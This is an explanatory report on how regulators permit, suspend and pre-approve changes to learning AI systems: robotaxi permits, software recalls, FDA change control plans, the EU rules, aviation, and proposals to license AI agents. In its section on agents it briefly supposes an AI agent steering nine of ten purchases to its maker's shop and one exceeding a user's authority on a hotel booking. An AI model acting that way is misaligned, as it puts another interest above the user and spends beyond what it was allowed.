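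The British paper proposes a flexible approach, with shared requirements for safety management and validation in actual vehicles. This seems right, because the authority could examine the developer's organisation and training methods once, and each carmaker would still have to show that the system worked with its own sensors and brakes.

The UN's cybersecurity rules offer a partial model. According to the answers summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, a vehicle must have its own cybersecurity approval before anyone adds a separately approved electronic unit, and different authorities may approve the two. The vehicle manufacturer and the unit's supplier need a data-sharing agreement, and the supplier must tell the manufacturer when support for the unit will end. The UN group still has to discuss what should happen then. The end of support could be a serious problem for driving software,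 because a car built to last fifteen years would gradually become less suited to its roads if the developer stopped retraining the model after eight.

Approving the software separately would make it easier to withdraw a faulty version from every brand that used it. The withdrawal would also be more disruptive, because one supplier's mistake could stop cars from several manufacturers on the same day.

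### California's company permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses human drivers individually, but it issues driverless-car permits to manufacturers. *Tickets, geofences, and 1M miles* (Oitzman, 2026) describes the current stages. A robotaxi company must drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver to get a permit for driverless testing. It must then drive another 50,000 miles under that permit before it can carry paying passengers. Heavy trucks need a million miles in total, at least 200,000 of them on California's public roads.

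A mileage threshold ensures that a company has some experience, but it is weak evidence of safety. A company that drives 50,000 miles without a given kind of event can be 95% confident only that such events happen less than about once every 17,000 miles, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths. Twenty busy cars could together drive 50,000 miles in under three weeks. The permit's value therefore depends on the DMV's other checks and its readiness to withdraw the permit.

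People who drive the cars remotely still need a California driving licence and an individual permit, even if they take over only briefly. The state issues no separate licence for the software that drives the rest of the time.

### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

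Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. It said the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the company hadn't at first shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time. Cruise could still test its cars with safety drivers, but it soon paused that too.

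In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had taken the milder step of asking the company to halve its driverless fleet while officials investigated. That exposed fewer people to any fault, but every remaining car ran software that could make the same mistake in October.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November so that they would stay still after a similar crash. If the software had been the only problem, the DMV could reasonably have suspended that version and let the company apply with a new one. But a regulator that relies on a company's evidence can't easily approve the company's next version if it believes the company has hidden something. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

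### Tickets without a driver

In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, but there was no driver to ticket, according to newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse*. Since 1 July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

According to Oitzman, the manufacturer then has 72 hours to send the DMV its data and an explanation, or 24 hours if the officer marks the violation as especially dangerous. According to newmobility.news, these deadlines apply to the officer's report. The DMV decides what the company must do about the violation. Repeated or unresolved violations can lead to restrictions on where the cars operate, or to a ban.

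These notices could be more useful to the DMV as information than as punishment. Unlike a human driver's ticket, which records one person's mistake, a notice may show what every copy of the software will do at a similar junction.

The number of notices is harder to interpret. American investigators documented at least 24 incidents in which Waymo cars in Austin, Texas, passed stopped school buses. A person who did this 24 times in part of a school year would probably lose their licence. But if each car counts as a separate driver, many presumably had clean records. Neither count is satisfactory, because a larger fleet meets more school buses. An authority would do better to measure how often the software passes the stopped buses it encounters, and to check whether the latest version still does so.

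### A responsible company for every British car

Britain plans to combine most of these approaches. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires authorisation before the law treats a car as self-driving, and the car must also have type approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle both. To be authorised, the vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally in specified places and circumstances, without anyone watching the road.

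An authorisation can cover identified vehicles or a whole type. A type must be described with the aim of making the official assessment "equally applicable" to every vehicle it covers. This would make it hard to keep a type authorisation for cars that had each learned different things. The minister could still authorise those cars individually, but somebody would have to assess each one.

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle's driving up to standard. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that it should have enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life. This could protect owners from developers that would otherwise stop supporting older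 cars, but no financial test can guarantee that a company will survive for fifteen years.

If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. Regulations can make this licence expire unless the operator renews it. One company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity. When the roles are separate, the division is like that between an airline and an aircraft manufacturer.

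Under UK law, the minister may suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle commits a traffic infraction, stops meeting the self-driving test or breaches a requirement. The minister may also suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone while officials investigate. Ordinarily, the minister must first notify the company and consider its reply. Less severe options include an order to fix the problem, a fine or a change to the authorisation's conditions. Companies that mislead the regulator about safety can face prosecution, and managers who connived in it can go to prison.

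A suspension takes effect when the minister notifies the company, even if the car's owner hasn't heard about it. Someone could therefore set off in a car that had lost its permission an hour earlier. The Act calls for safeguards against this. It also protects people from prosecution for how the car drove itself if they couldn't reasonably have known about the suspension.

Officials will also be able to stop individual cars. UK Parliament (2024) extended an existing power to prohibit people from driving defective vehicles. For authorised automated vehicles, a breach of the authorisation requirements or the operator rules will count as a defect. An inspector could therefore take a mechanically sound car off the road because its company had breached a requirement.

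### How much of the British scheme is in force?

Only the part on passenger services operates so far. The main provisions and the regulations for these permits came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. The permits are renewable licences for companies. They last no more than five years, and companies must apply for renewal between six and two months before expiry, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*. Early permits are to be short, with longer ones issued as confidence increases.

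The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which tests human drivers, runs the scheme. It and VCA have adapted its driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot projects. The Next Web reported that by early September no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

London's first robotaxi service has instead used the older minicab rules. newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026) describes a "triple lock", in which Transport for London licenses the operator, the driver and the vehicle. The software developer Wayve and the ride company Uber now have all three licences, but a licensed driver must supervise every trip.

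The national government grants permits for driverless services in London, but Transport for London must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for transferring the power to grant permits to Transport for London. A city authority knows its streets better than the national government does, but having every city reassess the same software would be wasteful. The present division makes sense if cities concentrate on local matters such as congestion and access for disabled passengers.

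No car can yet be authorised under the Act, because Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister, Lightwood (2026), said the government would put the statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to a consultation that ran until September. The government has also promised to consult on the details of authorisation. In *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme*, Jones Day (2026) expects the Act to come fully into force from late 2027.

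Officials have yet to decide how the scheme will treat retraining. In December 2025, the Department for Transport asked the public when a software change should require a new authorisation. The Welsh Government (2025) lists the responses as still under review. In a separate government consultation on safety principles, some people suggested continuous learning across a fleet as a mark of good automated driving, but the draft principles leave it out (UK government, *Automated vehicles*, 2026).

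### Recalls by software update

Because the US federal government doesn't approve cars before sale, its main remedy is a recall, in which the manufacturer fixes a safety defect for free. Software defects are often fixed with an over-the-air update, without a trip to a garage.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo updated its fleet by mid-January and filed a recall covering 444 vehicles in February. Because the cars had already been fixed, the recall served mainly to put the fault on public record.

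An update can reach every car without solving the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States to add warnings and checks to Autopilot, its driver assistance system. The following April, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. A manufacturer can prove that it has installed new software much more easily than it can prove that the software is safe.

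A recall also does not revoke permission to operate. The cars may usually stay on the road while the manufacturer prepares the fix, unless the company stops them or a state suspends the company's permit. Federal law covers vehicle safety, and the states decide who may drive. Driving software falls under both, so California could suspend Cruise's permits while Cruise filed a federal recall of the same cars.

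The federal rules now in preparation would change this only slightly. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver, such as those on gear selectors and windscreen wipers. This would help manufacturers sell cars without manual controls, but it wouldn't set a standard for how the software drives. In January 2025, the agency had proposed AV STEP, in which it would review companies' safety processes and set terms for taking part. That would be closer to a licence, though the programme would be voluntary. NHTSA's more recent project, updated guidance, is also voluntary, and the agency will take comments on it until at least July 2027.

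### Stopping a car, a version or a company

| What the authority stops | Problems it can deal with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | A crooked sensor, a missed update or harmful local learning | Other copies may have the same fault |
| One software version | A fault introduced by retraining | The whole fleet stops unless another version is ready |
| One vehicle design | Unsuitable brakes or sensors | Owners may wait months for new parts |
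| One company | Dishonesty, careless testing or poor supervision | Safe vehicles stop along with unsafe ones |

The two Waymo crashes in Phoenix show why stopping a single car is a poor response to a fault that other cars share. If officials had suspended the first car as soon as it hit the pickup, the second car would still have hit the same pickup. Suspending the software version would have prevented the second crash, but it would also have halted the whole fleet for a fault that appeared only near towed vehicles.

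Reverting to the previous version can be a good compromise, but only if that version is still authorised, runs on every car and has no serious fault. An authority could make keeping such a version ready a condition of each company's permit. Cars that learned separately might have no common version to go back to except the one they left the factory with.

The authority must also consider how the cars will stop. During a large power cut in San Francisco, several Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles. An order that disabled 3,000 robotaxis at once could block emergency vehicles across a city. In October 2026, a British paper to the UN group defined "remote termination" as disabling automated driving features until someone rescinds the order. For most faults, the order should let cars finish their trips or reach a safe parking place before it takes effect.

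California and Britain let regulators restrict where the cars may drive instead of halting them. That works only if regulators know what causes a fault, so after an unexplained death a full suspension may be the only safe choice.

A company should hold the main permission for its fleet of identical cars, since it chooses the training data and decides when to release an update. The permission should name the approved software versions so that an authority can withdraw approval for one version without closing the company. Individual vehicles need registration and inspection, but they don't need their own driving tests unless they learn separately. If vehicles learn separately, the authority needs a way to examine and suspend each one.

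### Who pays when a product learns after sale?

Permission and liability are separate questions, and a car can injure someone while complying with every condition of its approval. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. It expressly treats software as a product.

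A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. If a car learns on its owner's commute to pass cyclists too closely and then injures one, the manufacturer could argue under the old directive that the car had no defect when it left the factory. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Its preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

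If a supplier's driving software was defective, the cyclist can claim from the supplier as well as the carmaker. A garage that substantially modified the car outside the manufacturer's control, for instance by installing its own driving software, would be liable as a manufacturer for what it changed.

The cyclist still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is difficult with a neural network. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut that presumption. Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. A manufacturer that released an update without a required approval could therefore find its case much harder to defend.

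The manufacturer may be able to escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. Some countries may exclude this defence. Where it is available, companies will probably use it for learning systems, arguing that no one could have foreseen what a particular car would learn. That argument will be harder to make if they chose to let the car learn without any check on the results.

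An injured cyclist will usually claim first from the car's motor insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. To do so, the insurer will need to know which software was driving and what it had learned by the day of the crash.

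## Can a regulator approve future changes in advance?

Reviewing every retrained model delays improvements, but without any review, the approval soon covers only software that is no longer used. As a compromise, the United States lets medical device manufacturers describe the changes they expect to make and how they will check them, and the regulator approves this plan along with the product.

This is stricter than the Dutch proposal to audit a carmaker's AI management system, because the regulator sees which kinds of change the manufacturer plans to make. The European Union has adopted versions of the idea for AI and machinery, while aviation regulators have been more cautious.

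### The three parts of a change plan

Most AI medical devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission.

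Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" approved by FDA. The current advice on writing one for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer wants to make.
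- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol will reduce the risks.

FDA says the impact assessment has to consider the changes together as well as one by one. For example, new training data and a new way of processing the images might each make a cancer detector slightly more likely to raise an alarm. Each change might be acceptable alone, but together they could lead to too many healthy people having biopsies.

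FDA can also require the manufacturer to notify it or others if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. A competitor that wants to show its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan. Otherwise, a device that had become slightly worse after several updates could set a lower standard for the competitor's product.

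### Updating a device that reads lung scans

Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), lung scarring with no known cause. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive".

FDA authorised the device in 2024, but its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* sets out several reservations. The test scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not apply to modern scanners. FDA also disagreed with the main pass marks in the company's study, because they compared the device with different standards in a way that favoured it. It found only a "small probable benefit" and required a further study after the device went on sale.

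In November 2025, the FDA cleared a change plan for Fibresolve (FDA, 2025). Its maker, Imvaria, may alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add information such as the patient's age and lung function, as long as the device still uses the scans. Before releasing a new version, the company must test it to the same statistical standards as the original and show that it performs no worse than the previous version, within an agreed margin.

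*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made this way. One co-author, Joshua Reicher, is Imvaria's chief executive. Version 2 adds a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can breathe out after a full breath). If any of this information is missing, the device uses version 1. The team ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study.

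| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients correctly flagged, all scans | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Other patients wrongly flagged, all scans | 29 of 217 | 26 of 217 |
| IPF patients correctly flagged, thin-slice scans | 22 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Other patients wrongly flagged, thin-slice scans | 17 of 97 | 15 of 97 |

The thin-slice scans matter most because they are the kind Fibresolve is meant to analyse. The improvements are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan doesn't require an improvement. It uses a non-inferiority test, which a new version passes if:

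lower confidence limit of (new result − old result) > −10 percentage points

The measured difference in sensitivity, the share of IPF patients flagged, was +3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), so version 2 passed comfortably.

Ten points is a generous margin, since a fall that large would mean missing about eight more of the 83 IPF patients. Version 2 would still have passed this test if its sensitivity had fallen by four points and the confidence interval had extended as far below the estimate as it did. Three such updates in a row could lower sensitivity by 12 points if the company compared each version only with the last. Fibresolve's plan reduces this risk by also requiring every version to meet the original study's pass marks, although FDA had criticised those marks.

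Testing both versions on the same patients is efficient because it shows exactly which diagnoses changed. But FDA's doubts about the original data also apply to the update. If version 2 performs poorly on images from the newest scanners, scans from 2018 and earlier are unlikely to reveal it. Developers who reuse one test set for years may also choose versions that happen to suit those patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study wasn't a new independent validation.

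The plan still let Imvaria add a whole new model to its product without another FDA review, because the FDA had decided beforehand what kind of addition was acceptable. A robotaxi company might get similar permission to retrain its perception model for the same cities, sensors and speeds. It would need a new application to drive in snow or remove a sensor.

### How many devices have a plan?

Few manufacturers have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity but could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

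Use of predetermined change control plans has been growing in radiology, which accounts for most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The public summaries mentioned neither continuous monitoring nor the fall in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, but they are confidential, so doctors who rely on the devices can't check.

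FDA's guidance covers both retraining by people and "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. It is unclear whether any authorised plan permits continuous learning. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. Another paper, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, warns that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". In practice, plans have therefore mainly helped companies that retrain their models and release new versions.

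China doesn't allow medical devices to learn in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Its regulator, the NMPA, normally treats any change to the algorithm as a major change, which requires a new review. Retraining the same algorithm on new data is a major change only if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. Fibresolve's version 2 would probably have needed a new review in China because it added a new model, even though the results barely changed.

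Under the Chinese test for retraining, a manufacturer that tests less could more easily call its change minor, because a small study is less likely to find a significant difference. FDA's non-inferiority test, by contrast, is harder to pass with a small study, because the confidence interval is wider.

### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar principle to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or prioritises emergency calls. Before sale, the provider (normally the developer) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

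Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 128*) adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

Suppose a system for prioritising emergency calls adjusts itself every night based on how the day's cases turned out. Its provider could document that the system will learn only from completed cases, keep the same categories and always rank at least 95% of a fixed set of test calls correctly. Under that plan, the system could change every night without a new assessment. A score of 92% would be outside the agreed range.

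*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe this range. A provider might try something as loose as "the system will improve with experience", which would give an assessor almost nothing to check. FDA's three-part plan is a better model because it ties each permitted change to a test.

Europe and the United States may treat the same change differently. The FDA let Imvaria include a new architecture in its plan, whereas the AI Act's preamble cites a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment. A European provider could still argue that it had planned the change from the start, but this would be risky until regulators or courts settle the matter.

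For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself, so it may be the only one to judge whether its range of future changes is safe. This is much weaker than approval by an authority, although market surveillance officials can later inspect the documents and penalise the provider.

None of this is urgent for providers yet, because amendments to the Act agreed in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) sets out the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025.

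The Act leaves cars to type approval, so Article 43(4) doesn't apply to them directly. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, but these don't include Article 43(4). An EU rule that let carmakers agree future changes with a regulator in advance would therefore have to come through vehicle law.

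### Machines that learn within fixed limits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machinery, including factory robots, and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027 (Pilz, 2023). Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. But according to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A third party must also assess machinery with such systems built in, unless those systems have already been sold separately.

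The rule depends on what the learning software does. Learning a quicker way to stack boxes wouldn't make a robot need a third-party assessment, provided an ordinary light barrier stopped it whenever someone came close. The manufacturer would need one if a learning camera system triggered the stop instead.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the term might cover only systems that learn after sale, or also systems whose training ended before sale. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. But a camera system with a fixed neural network can also fail to recognise a person, which is a good safety argument for the wider reading.

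If a machine learns, the regulation limits what the learning may affect. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time.

Under this approach, the assessor approves limits on behaviour and, unlike the FDA, doesn't need a list of changes. Suppose a robot arm may move at no more than one metre per second inside a fenced area. It could learn thousands of ways to stack boxes, and the assessor wouldn't have to predict any of them. Robots from the same batch could even learn different things. But, as with run-time monitors, the devices that enforce the limits mustn't learn.

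Boundaries like these are harder to set for a car. An ordinary program can enforce a top speed, but a rule to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space works only if the car recognises them. If the car keeps learning how to recognise cyclists, its behaviour around them can change even if the rule stays the same. In-field learning is therefore easier to approve in advance for a fenced robot than for a car on a public road.

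### Why aviation regulators freeze the model

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which has finished learning before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps learning in operation, and treats the two as separate problems for safety assurance. Regulators can adapt existing methods more easily to learned AI, because the software they examine is the same software that will run in flight.

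The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar position in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The guidance covers models that the developer trains beforehand and freezes at the time of approval, and excludes learning in operation. A developer can still retrain the model on data from flights, but the new version is then a change to an approved design.

Freezing the model also lets aviation authorities order the same repair on every aircraft of a design when they find a dangerous defect in it.

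Aviation rules allow some changes without a new decision by the authority. In Europe, an approved design organisation may classify changes and approve minor ones itself, while major changes ordinarily go to EASA. Minor changes are those with no appreciable effect on airworthiness, so this arrangement is narrower than an FDA plan, which is specifically for changes that could affect safety.

### When a change falls outside the agreed range

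| Rules | What the manufacturer can settle in advance | What happens outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Listed changes, with tests and pass marks | A new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly alters the intended use |
| EU AI Act | Changes to the system and its performance | A new assessment if the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
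| EU Machinery Regulation | Learning within fixed safety limits | A new assessment if an unplanned change adds danger and calls for new protective measures |
| Aviation | Who may approve minor changes | Approval by the authority for major changes |

A change outside the range only sometimes requires going back to the regulator. If Imvaria departed from its plan by fixing a spelling mistake in a report, it would only need to record the change. If it retrained the model but skipped the agreed comparison with the previous version, it would need new clearance, because the change could significantly affect the device's effectiveness. Selling the changed device without that clearance would break federal law.

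These rules have the same weakness as the UN's rules on vehicle software updates, which is that the manufacturer usually decides first whether a change is inside the range. A specific plan makes a wrong decision easier to prove, because an inspector can check whether a company ran the five tests it promised much more easily than whether it correctly judged an update to be insignificant.

A machine that learns in the field could leave the approved range while nobody was monitoring it. To stay within that range, each machine would have to run the agreed tests on anything it learned before using the new learning.

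### The changes nobody foresaw

Critics can object that a plan covers only the changes a manufacturer foresees, and that the most important changes are often unexpected. A carmaker in 2019 could have planned to retrain its cars on more pictures of cyclists, but it probably would not have planned for crowds of people on rented electric scooters.

The FDA keeps plans for future changes narrow. The law firm King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the agency's 2024 draft guidance for all devices, which says a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". All other changes go through the ordinary process, so the regulator has to recognise which changes it has already approved but doesn't have to foresee every one.

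Requiring a review for changes outside the approved plan works well for unexpected changes, but an urgent safety fix that the plan doesn't cover may have to wait while less important updates go straight through. A faster procedure for such fixes would help.

Narrow plans help less when an expected change has an unexpected effect. Suppose a robotaxi company has permission to retrain its perception model and tests each version on 10,000 recorded scenes, 200 of which include a cyclist. The old version misses the cyclist in 1% of those scenes and the new one in 2%. On average, the new version misses two more cyclists in the test, which chance could easily explain. With 10,000 cyclist scenes, the difference would be about 100, which the company would be unlikely to overlook.

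Before approving the plan, the regulator therefore has to ask which groups of people an update might harm and whether the tests include enough of them. This can be difficult. Fibresolve's developers tested many subgroups, but some were so small that the team cautioned against drawing conclusions from them. A road authority that kept its own secret tests could add scenes to them after every serious incident, including dangers that neither side foresaw when they agreed the plan.

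A plan alone also doesn't help if the world changes and the manufacturer doesn't update the software. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because it isn't a reportable event. Plans should therefore include monitoring and set a performance level at which the manufacturer must investigate.

Kim (2026), a legal scholar, argues that regulating medical AI as a device is a critical error because the idea of substantial equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning. This seems too strong for a product like Fibresolve, which has one narrow task and whose versions a company can compare on the same patients. The argument is more persuasive for generative AI, which can answer almost any medical question, so no one could list all the ways retraining might change its answers. FDA is considering an assessment inspired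 partly by how clinicians earn their credentials, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

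## Could AI agents be licensed?

An approved list of future changes suits a product with one narrow task, but an AI agent might both book flights and negotiate with suppliers. Several proposals would therefore treat agents more like people in responsible jobs, limiting what they may do and letting an authority withdraw permission. Depending on the proposal, the licence holder could be the developer, the user, the company that offers the agent, or the agent itself.

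### Developers and users

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. Such a licence could require safety tests before release. But the developer of a general-purpose model often can't know whether a customer will use it to summarise letters or to spend money, so the licence couldn't set detailed limits on what a particular agent does.

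Governments could instead license users, as they license drivers. People would take a short course in safe and ethical use, then pass an exam before a provider gave them access to powerful AI. This might prevent some careless misuse, but a fraudster could pass the exam as easily as anyone else. Licensing users also suits agents badly, because someone who delegates a task doesn't control how the agent carries it out, and even a well-trained user can lose money when an agent misreads an instruction.

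### Agents that spend money

In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the futurist Sinéad Bovell proposes a licence only for agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets. An agent that fills in forms or helps to debug code wouldn't need one. Bovell calls the licensed group "level 5 autonomy", but these agents differ from the others in their power to make transactions, which an agent can have even if it checks every step with its user.

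A licensing company similar to Visa would verify the user's identity and issue a licence traceable to that person. The user would be responsible for the agent's purchases, as with a credit card, and an airline would have to check the licence before dealing with the agent. The company could revoke the licence of anyone who used an agent for fraud, and would shut down an agent that criminals had hacked. A business with 100,000 agents would link the agents that needed permission to one corporate licence.

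This would settle who pays for most wrong tickets. But Bovell's licence is more like a payment card than a driving licence, because nobody tests whether the agent is any good at buying tickets.

### A federal register

US Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would let people choose an agent to act for them on the largest online platforms, which would have to give the agent access on fair terms.

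The June text, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), requires a company to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before offering such an agent. The FTC could let companies register by declaring that they comply. The agency or an independent certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. This is closer to registration than licensing, because an agent could apparently shop for people for up to six months before anyone outside the company assessed it.

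The scheme borrows some features of a professional licence. An agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, protect the user's data, keep real-time records and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. Users can't waive these protections. The FTC can deregister a provider whose agent breaks the rules, although CyberScoop reports that the agency couldn't bar platforms from using a provider that fell short. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine give the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than expected.

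It isn't entirely clear whether the register would list agents or the companies that provide them. A summary by Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", but the draft bill requires providers to register. A registered company could apparently offer several quite different agents, and the registration rules don't cover what should happen when it changes one of them.

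In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), the law professor Ellen Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify compliance with the duties. She points out that agents can't reliably explain why they acted as they did, and that investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to one agent among several. She thinks the law could still push the technology forward if the institutions behind it were strong enough. Auditors could also learn a good deal without explanations. For example, a list of orders would give them reason to investigate an agent that chose its maker's own shop for nine purchases out of ten.

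### AI as a medical professional

Medicine offers the most developed model because it already has exams, limits on what each profession may do and boards that discipline people. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would allow AI to prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised it as a medical device and the state permitted it. Workman (2026) notes in *Automating Licensed Professions* that the bill doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake or how humans would stay involved. The bill would combine product approval with a state's general consent, and wouldn't create a licence that a medical board could suspend.

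*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes an actual licence for medical AI. According to a summary in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the AI would take national exams in particular skills, then work under supervision in accredited centres, much as new doctors do in a residency. Its licence would specify the tasks, the patients and the degree of autonomy. Each hospital could set tighter limits than the licence, and could switch the system off locally if its results were poor.

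Every year, someone would run an updated set of tests on the system and report its clinical results to a board. The board could put the system on probation, order changes, or suspend or revoke the licence. Liability would rest with the supervising clinician and hospital at first, and pass to the developer as the system gained autonomy. This shift in liability is useful because it gives developers a reason not to seek more autonomy than their evidence supports. But annual tests are too infrequent for a model that its developer replaces every few months.

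An editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, supported the idea but cautioned that regulators would have to decide who is responsible and find enough expertise. Responsibility is hard to assign because one company may build a model, a second may adapt it for hospitals and a third may supply its plug-ins.

The most detailed legal text is Iowa's *House Study Bill 766*, introduced in March 2026, which would license the company that runs a clinical AI service and grade the service's autonomy from L0 to L3. An L3 service could diagnose, treat and prescribe most drugs without a human checking each case, but it would first have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. The initial licence would be provisional for up to two years, and a new board could limit the places, conditions and number of patients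 it covered. The company would need the same level of malpractice insurance as a human specialist, and its owners would have to give their fingerprints.

To renew the licence, the company would have to show each year that the service still met its safety benchmarks. But the bill would also weaken the board. If the board missed its deadline, normally 90 days, the applicant could get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. The limits on a licence also wouldn't apply to consenting patients whose doctor confirmed, for example, that they lived in an area short of health professionals, an exception that could cover many people in rural Iowa.

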